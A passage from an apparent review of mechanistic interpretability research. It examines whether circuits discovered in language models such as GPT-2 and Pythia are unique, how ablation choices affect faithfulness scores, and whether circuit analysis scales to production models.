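This approach explains only models trained this way. A sparse model's agreement circuit may suggest what to look for in Llama or GPT-2, but those models might solve the task differently. Mixture-of-experts layers do not offer the same benefit, because their weights are mostly nonzero and the router leaves many unused for a given token.

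Parameter decomposition looks for small parts in a model that already exists. It splits the model's weights into a sum of simple pieces,

*W* = *W*₁ + *W*₂ + … + *W*ₙ

chosen so that each input needs only a few of them. A researcher can test the result by subtracting the pieces that a sentence supposedly doesn't need and checking that the output stays the same. Lepori and colleagues' circuit probing also selects parts of weight matrices, but only whole columns, whereas these pieces can cut across columns, neurons and heads.

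In Pythia-1b, one direction out of 256 in the main agreement head carries nearly all of that head's effect on the verb. The part of the head's output matrix that reads this direction would be a natural piece for a decomposition to find, and finding it without any examples of agreement would support the method. But the search favours few and simple pieces, as an autoencoder favours few active features, so it may make the same mistake of merging "plural" with "keys".

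## How much a discovered circuit explains

A high score alone doesn't show that a circuit is how the model does the task. That claim also implies that no other circuit would have scored as well, and that the result would hold with a different kind of ablation or a different set of sentences.

### Every circuit in a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether explanations are unique, using networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

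The researchers removed parts of the network in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each circuit by treating every neuron as a logical step whose result follows from the neurons feeding into it. On average, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched the intermediate steps of each. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network and compared the outputs. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they fitted the network in 159 ways. Researchers use this kind of intervention to support many claims about language models, but here it supported two incompatible accounts of one network.

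Larger networks made the problem worse, with the median number of readings rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. But the number fell when a network had to learn several logical tasks at once, at least up to four. A language model learns far more than four, so nobody can extrapolate from these counts to GPT-2. Some of the 85 circuits may also differ only by a connection that has no effect. Preferring the simplest circuit would remove such duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues report that this still left more than one explanation.

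### Twenty circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for different circuits that do the same task in the smallest GPT-2 model. Their search method learns which connections between components to keep. It rewards a circuit for doing the task with few connections and for leaving the rest of the model unable to do it. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with an added penalty for each connection reused from it.

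They set all removed connections to zero, a harsher test than replacing them with averages or with values from another sentence. For the choice between Mary and John, two circuits still got every sentence right. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, out of roughly 32,500 in the model, and they had only 96 in common. Three of the other tasks concern grammar:

| Task | Accuracy of the two circuits | Shared connections | Shared components |
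|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two names | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 64.2% |
| Match "himself" or "herself" to a noun | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 62.1% |
| Match "itself" or "themselves" to a noun | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 61.4% |
| Match "this" or "these" to a noun | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 55.3% |

The last two columns show what the circuits share as a percentage of everything in either one. The rival circuits mostly contain the same heads and feed-forward layers, connected differently. This is partly because the search penalised shared connections but not shared components, and because each circuit for choosing a name included about 70% of all components.

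Without the penalty, two searches that differed only in their random starting points shared 18.5% of their connections on the name task. A researcher who ran the search only once would not have seen how much the result could vary.

Chen and colleagues then collected 20 circuits for each task. On the name task, the circuits averaged 929 connections and 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 connections appeared in all 20. They take this as evidence against a common core, but it could just as well support one, because 20 random circuits of that size would almost certainly share no connections. The 11 connections alone also gave the right name more than 90% of the time.

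The circuits may be less independent than their small overlap suggests. Removing the first name circuit leaves 93% of the second intact, yet the model's accuracy falls to 46%, slightly below chance. If the second circuit were a complete alternative, the model should keep working. Either the few shared connections are essential to both circuits, or the rest of the damaged model interferes with the second.

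### A circuit of three connections

The researchers searched within the 11 shared connections for the smallest circuit that still worked. They found one with only three connections, which chose the right name in 86.7% of sentences:

1. The token embeddings feed the first feed-forward layer.
2. That layer feeds the values of head L10H7.
3. The head's output goes straight to the logits.

In the full model, the copy-suppression head L10H7 attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's score. How, then, can it produce the right answer almost alone?

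The circuit's wiring suggests an explanation that still needs testing. The head's queries and keys receive no input from the text, so the head attends equally to every token. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so "John" receives twice as much attention. Because the head lowers the scores of the names it attends to, it lowers the score of "John" more, and "Mary" ends up with the higher score.

If this is right, the circuit solves the task by using a head in a way that the full model doesn't. It would pass an accuracy test but still be a wrong account of how GPT-2 chooses the name. This is a more serious problem than having several correct circuits.

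Chen and colleagues use the three connections to argue that no part is indispensable. When they removed any one connection from the full model, accuracy stayed above 99%, but when they removed any two, it fell to about 31%. These results are puzzling because the connections form a single chain, so removing one should already break the chain, and removing a second should make little further difference.

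They also banned all three connections and repeated the search. With both name orders in the test set, no circuit exceeded 80% accuracy. When they searched separately for each order, they again found small circuits that worked well. Whether a part counts as essential thus depends on which sentences the researcher groups into one task. This fits Franco and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 uses different signals for the two name orders.

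### Does the mathematics guarantee rival circuits?

Chen and colleagues argue that large models must have rival circuits because the number of possible circuits is so large. Suppose that each circuit adds up contributions from *s* components, and that *D* is the number of output scores to compare across all test sentences. If no component can change a score by more than *B*, and differences smaller than *δ* don't matter, the number of distinguishable outcomes is at most about

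*K* = (2*sB*/*δ* + 1)^*D*

If there are more circuits than outcomes, at least two circuits must have nearly the same effect. A stronger version of this condition ensures that they also share few parts.

For GPT-2, however, the argument as written guarantees very little. The proof counts each head and feed-forward layer as one part, so the smallest model has 156 parts and at most 2^156 circuits. With the proof's rounding up, *K* is at least 2^*D*, so the condition already fails for a test set of 156 sentences. Counting the 32,500 individual connections instead would let the argument cover larger test sets.

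The proof also shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and it assumes that they agree with the full model. The experiments are therefore much better evidence for rival circuits than the theorem is.

### Different circuits, one computation

Circuits with different connections might still carry out the same algorithm. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this on a copying task. The model reads five unrelated words, a sixth word and ten others, then the first five again, and must predict the sixth. In each text, all the words were about equally common in the model's training data. The researchers ran ACDC on four levels of word frequency and on a mixture, three times each, in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

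The circuits found for rare and common words in Pythia-1.4b differed mostly because of the search and the particular examples, rather than word frequency. Circuits for different frequency levels shared 37% of their connections, but circuits for the same level, found with different random words, shared only 39%.

Circuits from repeated searches differed but performed almost equally well. A circuit found with one sample of words did about as well on another sample of the same frequency, with accuracy ratios between 0.99 and 1.02. Circuits usually transferred well between frequency levels too, although in Pythia-1.4b, circuits for common words got only 72% right on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this to the circuits for rare words being somewhat larger.

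The researchers then kept only the connections that appeared for at least three of the five kinds of word list. In every model except the smallest, this shared core recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy. It contained the familiar pair of previous-token and induction heads. In Pythia-1.4b, all 25 heads that attended from the last position to the answer appeared in the circuits for all five kinds of list. This is good evidence that the models use one copying mechanism with many interchangeable additions.

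Another experiment provides less evidence about how the model computes its answer. The researchers replaced the vector at the last position with the vector from a text with rarer or more common words, and the model almost always gave the answer from the other text. Once a model has computed an answer, replacing the whole vector transfers that answer regardless of how the model computed it.

A smaller experiment tested agreement using six-token prompts in which a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. Again, the circuits had different connections but worked for nouns of other frequencies, and a shared core recovered nearly all of their accuracy. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models to copy from the text after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another, and the method correctly found two mechanisms.

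The two studies, which share an author, Jingcheng Niu, are easier to reconcile than their titles suggest. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the search normally and found variations on a common mechanism. Chen and colleagues steered the search toward circuits that differed from one another and accepted any that got the right answers. Because Chen and colleagues didn't test whether these circuits pass on interchangeable information, their experiments cannot show how many algorithms the circuits represent.

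A stricter standard for success also leaves fewer competing circuits, though still more than one. Chen and colleagues used a search method that normally requires a circuit to reproduce all of the model's output probabilities. Under that requirement, the two least similar circuits for the name task shared 34% of their connections. When a circuit only had to produce the right name, the figure fell to 6.4%.

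For agreement, these results support claims about heads and the information they carry better than claims about exact connections. The claim that L13H7 carries the subject's number can remain true even if another search finds a different path into that head. A second search is unlikely to reproduce a diagram of several hundred connections exactly. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select.

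### The same circuit, very different scores

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on what replaces the signals from the parts outside it. In the copying experiment, ACDC used signals from a text that was identical except that the repeated words had been changed, so the removed connections still supplied much correct information. With these replacements, the circuits in the four larger models got about 88 to 96% of answers right. When average signals were used instead, accuracy across the five models was between 14 and 68%. When the signals were set to zero, the larger models' accuracy fell almost to chance.

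The type of ablation also changes which circuit a search finds. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on the name task with the same threshold for each type. The circuits averaged 353 connections when the method swapped in values from another sentence, and 2,195 when it used zeros. Reports of a circuit's size therefore need to include the type of ablation.

A less visible choice is what to count as part of the circuit. If a circuit includes the connection from head A to head B, a strict test keeps only that connection. A looser test, which most earlier studies used, keeps everything A sends to any component. For the connections in Pythia-1.4b shared by all five kinds of word list, accuracy was 12% under the strict test and about 97% under the looser one. A reader who saw only the 97% figure would think the circuit explained almost everything, although most of that accuracy depended on connections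 the search had not selected.

None of these tests is the single right one, so a result is more convincing if it holds under several kinds of ablation. Few circuits are published with such a comparison.

Average scores can hide a circuit's failures too, as Miller and colleagues warned in 2024. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3 on every sentence. A circuit with a difference of 6 on half the sentences and 0 on the rest has the same average. If ablating everything gave a difference of 0, this circuit would score 100%, even though it has no preference on half the sentences. Also in 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found ordinary inputs on which the circuit for choosing a name fails systematically.

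### Hypothesis tests and a shared benchmark

Shi and colleagues proposed a more formal check in 2024. They turned three requirements (faithfulness, necessity and minimality) into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits from earlier research. Circuits built into a model by hand did well, but circuits discovered in trained models met the requirements only to varying degrees.

A discovered circuit can still be useful if it fails a strict test of necessity, because backup heads alone can cause that failure. But a high faithfulness score doesn't show that the circuit meets the other two requirements.

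In 2025, Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on the same models and tasks. One part tests how well the methods find small circuits that preserve a model's behaviour, and another tests how well they find where a model represents a particular variable. On the second part, DAS did best, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the model's own neurons.

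EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients to estimate the importance of each connection, had the best average result for finding circuits. Arora and colleagues later reported that RelP did better than the other attribution methods on the benchmark, which adds to their evidence from agreement.

A method that does well on average on a benchmark may still do poorly on a new task. In the copying experiment, Bayat Makou and colleagues compared EAP-IG with ACDC at equal circuit sizes. In the larger models, EAP-IG circuits recovered 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79 to 99% for ACDC. EAP-IG needed up to five times as many connections as ACDC to reach half the model's accuracy. It ranks each connection separately, so the top-ranked connections may not form a working path.

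The benchmark also rewards methods for finding one small, faithful circuit. Chen and colleagues point out that it doesn't test whether a different circuit would have scored equally well. A method could rank first and still return a different set of connections on every run.

### From GPT-2 to production models

Much of the evidence comes from small models. The rival circuits come from the smallest GPT-2 and Pythia-160m, and the copying study looked at models with up to 1.4 billion weights. The largest GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, and developers often keep the sizes of their strongest current models secret.

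The number of weights is not the best guide to how hard the search will be. ACDC tests connections between components, so the numbers of layers and heads matter more. If *L* is the number of layers and *n* is the number of heads per layer plus one feed-forward layer, a Pythia model has

*n*²*L*(*L* − 1)/2 + 2*nL* + 1

connections. Pythia-410m has 80,581, while Pythia-1b has only 10,009 because it has fewer layers and heads. By almost the same count, the largest GPT-3 would have about 43 million, more than 500 times as many as Pythia-410m. Each test would also take far more computation. The copying study alone used about 736 hours of processing on graphics chips.

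Researchers can use methods that need less computation, but these often give less detail. In their study of pronouns, Trinley and colleagues trained DAS at every second layer of the smaller models. This took too much computation for models with 32 to 72 billion weights, so they used simpler patches on 200 examples to choose the layers.

ACC++ remains practical in Gemma 2 2B, where its circuits for the name task average 87 components, but a circuit can be much harder to interpret than to trace. Franco and colleagues found reliable labels for 63% of the signals in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia-160m and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. Three models from different families are too few to establish that this share falls as models get larger.

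Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind got a similar result in 2023, in an early attempt on a large model. They studied how Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, answers multiple-choice questions. Standard methods such as patching still worked. The researchers found heads that copy the letter of the right answer, and concluded that these heads partly track an item's place in the list. This explanation held only in part when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters.

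By 2025, researchers were tracing circuits in a commercial product, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's attribution graphs and attention studies of the model show that analysis at this scale is possible, at least for people with access to it. However, Lindsey and colleagues, who applied the graphs to a wide range of tasks that year, reported that they gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are a selection of successes.

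None of this work identifies an agreement circuit comparable to Pythia-1b's in a production model. It is reasonable to expect larger models to have heads that carry number too, since several small models do. But a larger model has more room for alternative routes, so its circuit may be harder to isolate even if the basic steps are the same.

### Do circuits add up to an explanation of a model?

Most circuit studies explain how a model makes one choice in sentences built from a few English templates. A collection of such circuits would explain a whole model only if researchers also knew how the circuits share parts and what happens when several are active at once. An ordinary sentence may require a verb form, a pronoun and a fact at nearly the same time.

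Some evidence suggests that parts of circuits are reusable. In 2024, Merullo and colleagues found that the circuits GPT-2 Medium uses to choose a name and to name the colour of an object share about 78% of their heads. The number direction that Ferrando and Costa-jussà found in Gemma 2B works in both English and Spanish. If such cases are common, each new circuit will require less work than the last. But shared heads can carry different signals, and circuits change during training, so researchers would need to check a catalogue of parts made for one model against the next.

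Researchers disagree about whether they should still aim to reverse engineer models completely. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had moved away from that goal towards what they call pragmatic interpretability. They propose starting with a concrete safety problem, measuring progress on a task that stands in for it, and trying simple methods first. On this view, a partial explanation is good enough if it helps solve the problem.

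That same month, Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, defended the more ambitious goal of fully understanding how networks work. He thinks partial progress towards this goal is already valuable. Weight-sparse models are one way to pursue it.

The disagreement is more about priorities than about the state of the evidence. Nanda also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) with researchers from Anthropic and several other organisations. Nobody in the debate claims that anyone has completely reverse-engineered a large language model.

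Méloux and colleagues argue that whether rival circuits are a problem depends on the aim of the explanation. Several explanations can be acceptable at once if they only have to predict or control a model. They read Wu and colleagues' defence of DAS this way because it rests partly on the method's success at prediction and control. But they consider current tests too permissive if an explanation has to identify the one mechanism a model uses. They suggest requiring researchers to account for the parts they leave out and to combine several kinds of evidence.

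The practical standard may be no easier to meet. To be useful for predicting errors, an explanation of agreement has to work on sentences that researchers didn't use to find it, but the circuit in Pythia-1b loses much of its control over the verb after a single adverb.
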